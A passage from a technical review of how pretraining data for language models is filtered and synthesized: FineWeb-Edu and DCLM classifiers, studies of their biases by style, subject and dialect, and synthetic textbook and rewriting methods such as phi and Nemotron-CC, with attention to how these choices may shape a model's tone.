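All these rates measure agreement with Llama, not with teachers. The choice of grader also matters. Hugging Face tried averaging grades from Llama and two Mistral models, but one of the Mistral models tended to give high grades, which raised the averages. A model trained on the resulting selection did worse, perhaps because the higher grades let in more poor pages.

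### DCLM's classifier and the SmolLM2 blend

The main alternative comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, a benchmark for comparing training datasets. Like the GPT-3 and LLaMA filters, its filter selects pages that resemble a set of good examples, rather than grading them against a written definition of quality.

DCLM uses fastText, a very small classifier that classifies text by its single words and pairs of neighboring words. The training set has 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models. The rest come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and each example is a question with its top-voted answer. Including word pairs raised two of the three reported test scores by about a point and slightly lowered the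 third.

With this design, the classifier can easily learn to treat the register of its examples as part of quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples and inspected its mistakes. Many pages that it gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as poor. This evidence comes from individual cases, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

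*Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial, and measured how the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters changed their proportions. Copying FineWeb-Edu's proportions, without using its scores to pick individual pages, preserved up to 84% of the gain from filtering. Copying DCLM's proportions worked considerably worse, although its filter also favors certain formats. Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore seems to come from the kinds of pages it selects, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it picks within each kind.

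Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, compared the two datasets while developing a small model at Hugging Face. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of each dataset and of two blends:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
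| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests of school knowledge, and DCLM on the three tests of everyday reasoning. Ben Allal and colleagues chose the blend with 60% FineWeb-Edu, which came close to the better of the two datasets on most tests. Its average over the six tests was only slightly higher, at 52.0 against 51.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 51.5 for DCLM. The blend with 40% FineWeb-Edu averaged 50.9 and did worse than either pure dataset on ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA. There is no obvious reason why mixing in those proportions should hurt, so some of these differences may be noise.

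Blending also eases the shortage of text, since DCLM adds 3.8 trillion tokens to FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion. When FineWeb-Edu makes up 60% of the blend, one pass over it is enough for about 2.2 trillion tokens of blended text, and four passes are enough for about 8.7 trillion.

The two filters favor different registers. FineWeb-Edu selects text that explains a school subject to a general reader, whereas DCLM selects text that answers somebody's question, in a style Ben Allal and colleagues describe as more diverse and conversational. A model trained mostly on FineWeb-Edu might therefore lecture by default, while one trained on DCLM might address the reader as "you" and reply. DCLM's filter could even bring a base model closer to the tone of an AI assistant before any post-training, because language models wrote many of the positive examples used to train the filter. These are guesses based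 on the selected text, and the SmolLM2 comparison can't confirm them because it measured accuracy, not tone.

### Later versions and other languages

Developers still use FineWeb-Edu directly. *ENGGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian company's 16-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens in three stages. FineWeb-Edu supplied 52% of the first stage, 48% of the second and 21% of the third, where mathematics, code and instruction data replaced much of it. That adds up to about 1.1 trillion tokens, less than one full pass over the original dataset. Text selected by a single classifier therefore made up 45% of the model's pretraining data and almost all of its English web text.

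Other developers combine the two approaches. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's classifier alongside one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had graded highly for educational value. *MiniCPM4* (2025) trains its classifier on a mix of highly graded pages, DCLM's two sources, real teaching materials, synthetic textbooks and selected web text. It then uses the classifier's decisions as training examples for the next version. Repeating this step may make the filter more consistent, but it could also reinforce the first version's stylistic preferences.

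The method also works beyond ordinary prose. Ben Allal and colleagues wrote new prompts to grade math web pages for step-by-step reasoning, and built separate classifiers for 15 programming languages. Filtering Python code this way raised a model's score for writing Python programs from 20.7 to 25.6.

Adapting the filter to another language requires choosing a grader for that language as well as translating the prompt. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) graded 50 Romanian pages by hand and added 50 translated pages from FineWeb-Edu with their existing scores. They used these 100 pages to choose Google's Gemma-3-12B as the grader, then had it grade more than a million pages. They trained one small model on those grades to predict educational value, topic, format and the level of schooling a reader would need.

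Researchers filtering Romanian web pages kept those that scored at least 3.5 on a five-point scale of educational value, then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The resulting model scored higher on Romanian versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag than the same model trained on unfiltered pages. However, the filter increased the share of pages about food and dining, which the English filter reduces. The same scale can therefore select a different mix of topics in another language, and might affect the model's tone differently too.

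### Scoring several properties at once

A single score doesn't distinguish calm explanations from moral lessons, and it can hide other differences too. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste et al., 2026) points out that a legal analysis may be carefully reasoned but get a low educational score, while a page with a high score may be heavily commercial or out of date.

Idahl and colleagues' models label each page with 18 properties, including educational value, depth of reasoning, type of content, intended audience, commercial bias and safety. A developer could, for example, select pages with careful reasoning and little commercial bias, regardless of their educational value. The models cover 57 languages, and the team has released labels for more than three billion documents.

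Nemotron-CC is a web dataset that several classifiers had already sorted into five quality levels. When checked against the labels, the top levels were better on average, but the "high" level still contained marketing pages and pages with little information. Among German documents, 7.4% of those in a PDF collection had high educational value, compared with 0.6% of those in a large web collection. Developers who want more educational text may therefore find it in PDFs without making their web filter stricter.

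The extra detail takes much more computing. The largest model has 4 billion parameters and processes about 50,000 tokens per second on one H100, so labeling 15 trillion tokens would take more than 80,000 hours, compared with 6,000 for FineWeb-Edu. The labels also come from a model trained to imitate other models. On 3,000 test documents, its agreement with Google's Gemini-3-Pro was 0.779 on a combined scale where 1 is perfect, and Idahl and colleagues didn't compare its labels with human judgement.

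They also haven't yet tested whether filtering by these properties produces better models. They cite some evidence that combining scores can help. Meta-rater, an earlier system, combined four quality ratings with existing measures and made a model learn twice as fast.

None of the 18 properties covers whether a page passes moral judgement, and only the safety label comes close to measuring hostility. Researchers could still use the labels to study moral stance, for example by selecting encyclopedia entries and tutorials with the same educational value, training otherwise identical models on each set, and comparing what the models write about theft.

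## Checking what the classifier rewards besides teaching value

The FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores depend on more than teaching value. They rise somewhat when a page reads like Wikipedia, they vary widely by subject, and filtering by them leaves very little African American Language. Researchers have audited older quality filters in more detail and found some similar biases. Filtering with the classifier does improve benchmark scores, but those gains are weak evidence of how it affects a model's tone.

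### Wikipedia style

One way to test whether a classifier rewards style is to change how a page is written while keeping its content the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had an assistant model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

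| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Pages that pass a cut at 3 only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The percentages come from the body of the paper. In the abstract, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Either figure is large compared with the share of pages that normally pass, which was 7.5% on the model card's test pages. If few pages went from passing to failing, rewriting the whole web in this style would nearly double the number that pass.

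Rewriting changes some pages' scores much more than others. A lesson on binary code already scored 4.17 and went to 4.15. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79 but still failed. A review of a chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes, although the rewritten review is no more useful in a classroom than the original.

The style change also alters how the tea review expresses an opinion. The original reviewer calls the tea one of the most perfect cups they have had, while the new version reports that "a user" described it that way. The same change would turn the angry post about a stolen bicycle into a report that the owner was angry. A classifier that scores the new version higher would select text that reports judgements over text that makes them. This is a guess from one example, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't look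 at moral content.

Some of the rise reflects what Hugging Face wanted, since its grading prompt penalizes disorganized writing, which a rewrite can fix. The rewrites also sometimes change content. The binary code lesson, for example, gained a closing sentence that recommends it to educators, and mentioning teaching might itself raise a score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge such inaccuracies and call their numbers approximate. They also didn't test the reverse, recasting textbook chapters as forum posts, which would show how much good teaching material the classifier drops because of tone.

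They then checked whether the problem starts with the grades the classifier learned from. Master's students graded 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students per page. On average, the students scored the pages 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did.

That gap probably overstates how generously Llama grades ordinary pages, because the 100 pages weren't typical. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz drew them from the pages whose classifier score changed most after rewriting, so style matters unusually much on these pages. They also sampled evenly across Llama's grades, which puts Llama's average at about 2.5, while random web pages average about 1.2 on the classifier.

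Picking so many pages with high grades creates a gap by itself, because some of those grades will be high by chance. Suppose the students and Llama would give random pages the same average of 1.2, with the same spread, and that their grades correlate at 0.7. On pages where Llama's average is 2.5, the expected gap is

(1 − 0.7) × (2.5 − 1.2) = 0.39

In this invented case, half of the reported difference appears even though Llama is no more generous than the students overall. The result also doesn't show that Llama rewards Wikipedia style. Researchers could test that by having Llama grade both versions of each page.

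### Subjects and word associations

The classifier's bias by subject is easier to see than its bias by style. One sign of it is the shift towards education and history and away from entertainment and travel. Another comes from the perplexity figures that Penedo and colleagues published for Wikipedia articles by subject, where lower figures mean better predictions. The articles share roughly the same register, so differences between the figures mostly reflect subject.

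| Wikipedia articles on | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 | −22% |
| Physical sciences | 13.1 | 10.6 | −19% |
| Nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 | −16% |
| History by period | 12.9 | 11.0 | −15% |
| Philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 | −9% |
| Social sciences | 11.8 | 13.0 | +10% |
| Mass media | 14.4 | 18.1 | +26% |
| Sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 | +30% |
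| The arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +39% |

So the FineWeb-Edu model predicts Wikipedia articles better only when they cover something like a school subject. Penedo and colleagues deliberately didn't remove test articles from the training data, so some of the differences may come from copies of those articles on other websites. Those differences would still depend on subject, because the classifier would have kept the copies about mathematics and dropped the ones about films.

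The shift might change a model's own moral judgements, though whether it does is an open question. The filtered text has a smaller share of sport and celebrity coverage, which is full of everyday praise and blame, and a larger share of philosophy articles, which describe how people have thought about right and wrong.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that style and subject both affect a page's score. They sorted pages into 26 subject categories and took 20,000 from each. Science pages scored among the highest, but rewriting raised the average in every category. In books and literature, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored near or above the median of the originals.

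Penedo and colleagues also compared which words appear in the same documents as "man", "woman" and the names of religious groups, using about 10 billion tokens from each dataset. Their measure is high for words that are common in those documents but rare elsewhere.

| Term | Associated words in FineWeb | Associated words in FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| man | god, police, said, good | god, war, great, king |
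| woman | police, life, love, dating, family | pregnancy, cancer, mother, children, family |

Dating language was even stronger around religion words in the unfiltered set. Penedo and colleagues say the skews for gender, religion and age are not strong overall.

The filter removes a lot of dating language, but the text it keeps still links gender to particular roles and topics. Women appear more as patients and mothers than as partners, and men appear alongside kings and wars. History and health lessons contain these associations, so a filter for teaching value keeps them. These findings are based on word counts in the training data, and Penedo and colleagues didn't check whether the models repeat the pattern when they write.

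### Whose writing passes

The largest study of whose writing gets filtered out covers older filters, not educational-value classifiers. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that each had a page where the owners describe themselves. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six were quality filters, including replicas of those used for GPT-3 and LLaMA, and four were tools for identifying English text.

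For filters that give a score, the researchers looked at which groups were most common in the top and bottom tenths of pages. If a filter treated a group like everyone else, about 10% of that group's pages would fall in each.

| Filter looks for pages resembling | High shares in the top tenth | High shares in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and popular web articles (GPT-3) | correspondents 38%, game developers 37%, historians 34% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
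| Pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | wedding planners 21%, people who call themselves "momma" 20% |

These differences are related more to a page's subject than to its author's social rank. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but Lucy and colleagues describe the relationship as small. When they put subject, region, page length and type of owner into one statistical model, many of the subjects had stronger effects than the other factors. They had also expected organizations to do better than individuals, because organizations can pay editors, but they found the opposite. One set of rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages.

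When they scored pages by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia could predict them, 19% of pages from sites about God and church were in the top tenth, nearly twice the 10% expected if topic made no difference. Muennighoff and colleagues used a perplexity filter of this kind. A filter that uses Wikipedia as its standard may therefore increase the amount of religious writing, some of it with explicit moral teaching, even though Wikipedia itself is not preachy.

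Gururangan and colleagues also found large effects of subject in their study of school newspapers. In 10,000 opinion pieces, they estimated how each feature changed the score from the GPT-3 filter, with the other features held constant:

| Feature of the article | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| About Trump and elections, compared with food | +35 |
| About sport, compared with food | +25 |
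| Twice as long | +9 |
| Uses "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |

The filter therefore does penalize personal writing, but the effect is small compared with that of subject matter. The higher scores for schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas come from a separate analysis of whole newspapers, so they don't describe individual students. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's scores didn't match other measures of quality: ratings of news sites' factual accuracy, standardized test scores and literary awards.

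Stranisci and Hardmeier also studied older kinds of filter, looking at the people a text is about. They grouped named people by gender and by whether they were Western or had origins in formerly colonized countries or minorities. A filter for Wikipedia-like text removed 15% to 17% of mentions of men and 11% to 13% of mentions of women. A filter for text resembling popular web articles removed about 43% to 45% of mentions of men and 33% of mentions of women. Word lists and toxicity detectors mostly removed women's names more often than men's, so the effect of filtering on who appears in the data depends on the filter.

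The best evidence on educational-value classifiers concerns dialect. Deas and colleagues found a smaller share of African American Language in FineWeb-Edu than in any other collection they examined. They estimated its share at about 0.01% of documents in DCLM's dataset, roughly ten times the share in FineWeb-Edu, and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a web collection with little filtering. FineWeb-Edu differs from FineWeb because of the classifier, so the classifier probably caused the large drop in share between the two.

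The decline in real dialect could be smaller than the drop in raw counts, because the dialect detector makes many mistakes. In another web collection, native speakers confirmed only 23% of the texts it had labeled as dialect with the highest confidence. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which any good filter should remove.

Penedo and colleagues' table gives perplexity on two sets of tweets, one associated with African American users and the other with white users. It can be used as a check without counting documents.

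| Tweets | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 247 | 575 |
| White | 99 | 192 |

Filtering made both sets of tweets harder to predict, because tweets differ greatly from textbook prose. But perplexity rose by a factor of 2.3 for the African American tweets and 1.95 for the white ones, so perplexity on the African American tweets went from 2.5 times that on the white ones to 3 times. Since the models differed only in their training data, this is direct evidence that an educational-value filter makes a model relatively worse at predicting one group's writing. It doesn't show that the model judges that group differently, or that it adopts another group's morals.

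### Far from ordinary web text, or close to good text

A filter like DCLM's or GPT-3's learns to tell a set of good examples from random web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a filter mostly removes noise rather than picking the web pages most like the good examples.

Their argument starts from what such a classifier computes. If it has learned its task perfectly, it ranks pages by a ratio:

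(probability of the page among the good examples) / (probability of the page on the web)

A page can get a high score because pages like it are rare on the web. In an invented example, one kind of health article makes up 4 in a million of the good examples and 2 in a million web pages, so its ratio is 2. One kind of worked algebra problem makes up 1 in a million of the good examples and 0.1 in a million web pages, so its ratio is 10. The algebra problem ranks higher even though the health article is four times as common among the good examples.

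To see whether this happens in practice, Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with several different sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on the easier part of ARC. If the filter worked by imitation, it should also have made the models better at predicting the good examples. In most cases, their predictions improved at first and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

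They explained this by splitting one good set into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest-scoring group was also the closest to the ARC questions. So the classifier was in effect filtering the good examples too, keeping those that least resembled ordinary web text.

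Another method tries to select data that matches the good examples as a whole. When those examples were model-written answers, models trained on the selected data predicted them better than models trained on classifier-filtered data did, but scored lower on tests.

Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered text can be better than the good text used as the standard for filtering. They used a classifier to select the top 20% of a web collection and treated that as a large good set. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then filtered the web again with this new set as the standard, and a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. The second cut was also much stricter, which weakens this evidence. A fairer comparison would include the top 1% from the first classifier.

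Another of their experiments tests whether the score measures quality in general. They reasoned that a model trained on better text should predict even poor text better than a model trained on the poor text. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling the words of some documents, but it failed when they ranked text by classifier score. They conclude that the score reflects style, subject and closeness to the benchmarks more than quality.

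The word "noise" in the title can be misleading about tone, because ordinary web text includes people arguing, joking and consoling each other as well as spam and broken pages. A filter that selects against ordinary web text would discard these conversations along with the spam. That could make a model less conversational without making it much more like an encyclopedia.

The argument also doesn't carry over directly to FineWeb-Edu. Its classifier predicts grades rather than comparing good examples with random pages, so its ranking needn't follow the ratio. Nait Saada and colleagues did not test FineWeb-Edu.

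### What the benchmark gains can justify

Developers can answer most of this by pointing to benchmark results. Penedo and colleagues found that filtering raised scores on ARC and MMLU, and they set the cutoff where the trade-off was best, so they didn't need the classifier's score to measure only teaching value. Those gains already include the effect of the occasional page about tea that gets through. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models, so they can't say whether the pages that pass after rewriting would do any harm.

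This is a good answer for accuracy, but it would be weaker if the classifier's score depended only on style, because some of the gains should then disappear. A style filter would still remove broken sentences and keyword lists, which probably helps a model learn, and it might help a little with exam questions because they are written in formal prose. But it would keep a well-written page about perfume as readily as one about photosynthesis, even though the perfume page wouldn't help a model answer a science question.

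The evidence doesn't fit a filter that scores style alone. With such a filter, the FineWeb-Edu model should predict Wikipedia's articles on entertainment about as well as those on mathematics, relative to the unfiltered model. Instead, it did 22% better on one and 39% worse on the other. *Organize the Web* also found that copying FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats could preserve most of the gain. Most of the improvement on knowledge tests therefore probably comes from having more text on school subjects, although format is partly a matter of style and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

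A cleaner test would use three training sets: pages that fail the filter, the same pages rewritten in Wikipedia style, and pages that pass without rewriting. Comparing results from the first two would show the effect of style, and comparing the last two would show what the content adds.

The filter's effect on tone may not depend on whether style contributes to the benchmark gains. Even if the test found that Wikipedia style added nothing to scores, the classifier would still select for it, and the model would train on more text that reports opinions in the third person. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their models only on academic benchmarks, without instruction tuning, so a change in tone would not have influenced their choice of filter.

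## Writing and rewriting text in textbook style

Developers can have a language model produce textbook-like prose instead of searching the web for it. The model either writes new lessons from a list of topics or rewrites existing web pages in a chosen style, such as Wikipedia's. Both methods can raise benchmark scores, usually when developers mix the result with ordinary web text. Both also add another model's writing to the training data, usually a model that has been post-trained.

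### New lessons from a list of topics

Microsoft's phi-1, a small model for writing Python code, was an influential early example of the first method. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined about 6 billion tokens of code that a classifier had selected for educational value with less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI assistant model. After about 8 passes over this data, the base model solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Further training on 180 million tokens of synthetic exercises raised this to 50.6%.

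Most of that text was filtered code, so the scores don't show how much the textbooks contributed. Their effect is clearer in a smaller version with 350 million parameters, which solved 12.2% of the problems after training on unfiltered code, 17.7% with filtered code, and 20.1% with filtered code and textbooks. Filtering helped about twice as much as adding the textbooks.

The main difficulty was getting varied text. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that a model asked for a textbook many times will keep explaining the same concepts in the same way, so they varied the topic and the intended audience. One sample defines two kinds of matrix and continues, "Now, let's explore these concepts through examples." That sentence would fit an AI assistant's chat reply as well as a textbook.

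Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method to everyday reasoning and general knowledge in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, which introduced phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They chose 20,000 topics, put samples of web text into the prompts for variety, and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style lessons. Phi-1.5 trained on 150 billion tokens, 80% from these lessons and 20% from phi-1's data, which amounts to about six passes over the lessons (0.8 × 150 / 20).

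### What the synthetic text added to phi-1.5

Li and colleagues also trained two models for comparison. One, phi-1.5-web-only, was trained on filtered web text and code but no synthetic text. The other, phi-1.5-web, was trained on 300 billion tokens in total, about 40% from filtered web text, 40% from new lessons and 20% from phi-1 data.

| Test | phi-1.5-web-only | phi-1.5 | phi-1.5-web |
|---|---|---|---|
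| WinoGrande (what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| ARC, harder questions | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| HellaSwag | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| GSM8K, solved by writing code | below 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

The two models trained with synthetic text did far better on most of these tests but about the same on HellaSwag, where FineWeb-Edu also has no advantage over more conversational text.

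Both models were trained on 120 billion tokens of new lessons (80% of 150 billion and 40% of 300 billion). Adding 120 billion tokens of web text made almost no difference to the first four scores. Li and colleagues credit the web text for the better results in mathematics and programming. However, phi-1.5-web was also trained on twice as much of phi-1's data, 60 billion tokens instead of 30 billion, and that data is mostly code.

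The gap between phi-1.5-web-only and the other two is also hard to attribute to textbook style, because Li and colleagues picked their topics to teach common sense, which several of the tests measure. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out that synthetic textbooks might help because of the choice of topics rather than the quality of the writing.

### Rewriting web pages in a chosen style

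Rewriting avoids much of this problem because the topics come from the original pages. Maini and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, rewrite pages from C4 in four styles. Three of the styles were language simple enough for a toddler, terse and difficult language, and a question-and-answer conversation. For the fourth, they prompted the model for a paraphrase "in high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia".

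"Rephrasing the Web" limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model doing the rewriting often lost information from longer ones. It mixed rewritten and original text in equal parts so that the model trained on them would still learn to handle typing errors and messy prose.

Maini and colleagues report that this made pretraining about three times faster. On eight tests of general understanding, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture averaged 49.4%, compared with 47.3% for one trained on all of C4. Nearly 90% of that gain came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common false beliefs. The BoolQ score looks noisy, since a model trained on half of C4 beat the one trained on all of it by almost 5 points.

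Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied rewriting on a much larger scale, with separate prompts for Wikipedia style, textbook-like passages, summaries, lists and questions with answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared these prompts with others under equal conditions. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to rewrite pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5. For each prompt, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original.

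| Training text | Average score over 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.82 |
| Originals + textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| Originals + Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Originals + guided rewrite in the original author's voice | 13.72 |
| Originals + tutorials | 14.30 |
| Originals + questions with answers | 14.58 |
| Originals + tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Originals + mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

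Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style helped, but exercises and questions helped more, and textbook-like passages didn't help. This may be partly because the tests consist of questions, some of them mathematical. Good pages rewritten in Wikipedia style also scored lower than text from DCLM, a different web collection, which scored 13.77 without any rewriting.

A developer who chose prompts by these scores would produce more tutorials and worked problems, which address the reader, than encyclopedia entries. These scores are also no reason to remove the original author's voice, since the prompt that preserved it scored slightly higher than the Wikipedia-style prompt, though the 0.6-point difference may be noise.

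### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different blends of unfiltered Common Crawl pages and synthetic text generated by Mistral-7B-Instruct. They measured each model's loss on other text, mostly from The Pile.

| Training text | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
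|---|---|
| All rewritten pages | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for long runs |
| All synthetic textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds synthetic textbooks | Worse |
| One third synthetic textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

A finer search led to an estimate of about 30% for the best share of rewritten text. This figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5% for small models and short runs, and it rose with scale.

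Microsoft used far more synthetic text for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters that trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give this mixture:

| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
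| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, academic papers and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Training makes 13.8 passes over the new synthetic text, far more than the four or five that seem safe for Wikipedia. If Muennighoff and colleagues' formula applied to this text, those passes would help about as much as one pass over 9.7 times as much fresh text.

An ablation supported this choice. Abdin and colleagues took partly trained models and continued training each one in two ways, with the same number of additional tokens. One version made 4 passes over a fixed set of synthetic text and the other made 12, with fresh web text filling the remainder. The 12-pass versions scored higher on MMLU at every model size. Because they also trained on three times as much synthetic text, counting repeats, the comparison shows that extra passes over synthetic text improved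 scores more than new web pages did, but it doesn't show that repetition is harmless.

However, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 14.8 points lower than the earlier phi-3-medium on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, although it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also saw more hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact, in models trained only on synthetic text.

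The two studies disagree less than their ratios suggest. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict mostly human-written text, which favors training on human-written text. Abdin and colleagues measured exam scores, and the models in their repetition experiment had already trained largely on web text. A large share of synthetic text can therefore raise a model's exam scores while making it worse at predicting human-written text.

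A third comparison also favors blends. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested BeyondWeb, a rewriting system from the data-curation company DatologyAI. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, using mixtures of 40% synthetic text and 60% web text, or web text alone. The BeyondWeb mixture averaged 63.7% over 14 tests, compared with 61.1% for a mixture with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text, 58.6% for one with Cosmopedia (Hugging Face's collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories), and 56.6% for web text alone.

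BeyondWeb is part of a commercial product, and DatologyAI applied it to different source pages than the other datasets used, so the method may not explain all of the improvement. In a smaller experiment that is more informative about textbooks, plain summaries of web pages gave an average score of 46.7%, almost the same as Cosmopedia's 47.1%, while repeating the original pages gave 45.5%. Much of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may therefore come from packing information more densely. In longer training runs, the gains from a single style leveled off, while those from BeyondWeb's varied styles continued.

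### Complete books and separate lessons

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, tested whether it matters how synthetic lessons fit together. Their system retrieves web pages on a subject, groups them by topic, plans a table of contents and writes each section from about ten source passages. It produced 686,000 books (32 billion tokens) for four audiences and in four styles: textbook, tutorial, blog and wiki.

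The books made up 8% of the 200 billion tokens used in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a selected mixture of data. Only that 8% differed between models.

| Book portion of the mixture | Average over 28 tests |
|---|---|
| Complete synthetic books | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined together | 54.89 |
| Web pages rewritten one at a time | 54.73 |
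| The original natural books | 54.81 |

Models trained on complete books scored about 1 point higher than models trained on the same sections kept apart. The wording was identical, so register can't explain this difference. More than a fifth of the gain came from GSM8K, and Tao and colleagues trained each model only once. Complete books also came first in a second experiment with Llama3-8B.

The last two rows matter more for tone. Replacing natural books with pages rewritten by a model changed the average by only 0.08 points, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have no reason to object to the switch, even if it changed how the trained model writes.

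### The author model's voice

The text in these recipes is usually written by an assistant model. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote Cosmopedia, and *RePro* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was used for ReWire, the method that tries to keep the original author's voice. Accounts of phi-1.5 differ on which assistant was used. Maini and colleagues say GPT-3.5 wrote the phi textbooks, while the DatologyAI team names GPT-4 for phi-1.5.

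Post-training shapes how an assistant phrases things, what advice it offers and which judgments it avoids. These habits probably carry over into the lessons it writes. Here is an invented lesson on bicycle theft from an assistant:

> Having a bicycle stolen can be upsetting. It's important to remember that people steal for many different reasons. If this happens to you, consider contacting your local police.

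A schoolteacher might simply have written that stealing is wrong. The developer asked only for a lesson about theft, but the assistant's version also takes a moral stance by comforting the victim and partly excusing the thief. If the next model were trained on thousands of such lessons, it would learn this way of discussing wrongdoing along with the facts.

The assistant's influence should be stronger when it writes new text, because it supplies both the claims and the tone. In a rewrite, the original page limits what the assistant can say, but it can still soften an insult or add advice. Both points are inferences from how the methods work. Kang and colleagues list inherited bias as a risk of synthetic data, but checking for it was outside the scope of their study.

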